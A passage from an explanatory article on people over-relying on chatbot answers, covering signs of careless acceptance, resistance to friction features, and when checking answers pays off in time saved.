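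Liu and colleagues propose a response to each sign. If someone keeps pasting text, the program could highlight the names and numbers in it and look for sources that confirm them. If someone starts without reading the task, it could ask them to confirm what the task requires. If someone keeps asking similar questions, it could suggest looking elsewhere. They did not test any of these responses, so it is unknown how the responses would affect how often people accept wrong answers or reject right ones, the time they take, or their satisfaction.

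The signs are not ready for use in a product either. Liu and colleagues say they had too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. Some patterns came from very few people, such as the long pauses, which came from nine. Each piece of a recording also received the participant's over-reliance score for the whole task, so a ten-second burst of pasting could have a high score even if it contained none of the errors.

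Even software that is good at detecting careless behaviour would not detect wrong answers. An expert who recognises a right answer and pastes it at once may look like someone who hasn't read it. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and people are equally likely to paste right and wrong answers, about nine in ten warnings triggered by pasting would be about correct text. Users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Some would also object to software that records their clicks, particularly if their employer could see the results.

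### Why users and companies resist friction

People notice the effort each check takes but rarely see its benefit. With a 10% error rate, at least nine checks in ten find no error. Someone who skips a check and accepts a wrong answer may never find out, because the mistake affects a colleague instead or causes problems only months later. She can therefore easily conclude that checking is a waste of time, even when it isn't.

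Some resistance to friction is reasonable. One of Chen and Gero's participants already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, but the chatbot kept asking questions. Another objected to writing 100 words to get 50 back. These people had already done the thinking that the friction was meant to encourage. Many participants wanted to switch friction on and off themselves. ChatGPT users have been able to do this since July 2025 with Study Mode, which guides them through problems instead of just giving answers. An optional setting suits people who want to learn, but people in a hurry are unlikely to turn on a feature that slows them down.

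Companies that sell chatbots also have a reason to avoid friction. They promise to save people time, and a customer who finds one chatbot slow can switch to another. A company that judges designs by user ratings may drop the ones that work. People gave the worst ratings to the most effective designs in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, and ratings didn't identify the best format in the radiology experiment.

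Businesses that buy chatbots for their staff bear the losses from errors, so they could ask for extra steps that individual users would not choose, such as a required check before anyone sends a figure to a client. They would also have to allow time for the check, because a worker with the same deadline as before will probably click through it as quickly as she can.

### Saving checks for costly errors

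A checking step on every answer often takes more time than it saves. Suppose a user gets 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and loses an hour to each error she misses. A step that adds three minutes to every answer takes 300 minutes in total. If it helps her catch three more errors, it saves only 180. If the step appeared only on the 20 riskiest answers, and these contained five of the errors, it would take 60 minutes and save 90 at the same success rate.

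Users who check only some of a chatbot's answers need to choose the right ones. The chatbot's confidence can help, but it is often easier to judge how much harm an error would do than how likely it is. A user can't tell by looking at a growth figure whether it is wrong, but she knows whether it is going into a private note or a budget. A company could require a check before a payment, a change to a patient's medicine or a public statement, but not for brainstorming.

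The size of the loss is not always obvious in advance. A figure that someone jots down for her own use may end up in a colleague's presentation. So it would make sense to check work again when it changes hands or is used for something more important. The author is usually the best person to do this, as the analyst was with her sales report.

Users also need to check a few ordinary answers to find out how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose the user who thinks the error rate is 2% checks 20 answers chosen at random, but the rate is really 10%. If her checks catch 70% of errors, she has about a 77% chance of finding at least one. If the rate were 2%, the chance would be about 25%. The 20 checks would take 100 minutes, which she could spread over several weeks. She would have to repeat them when the company replaced the model.
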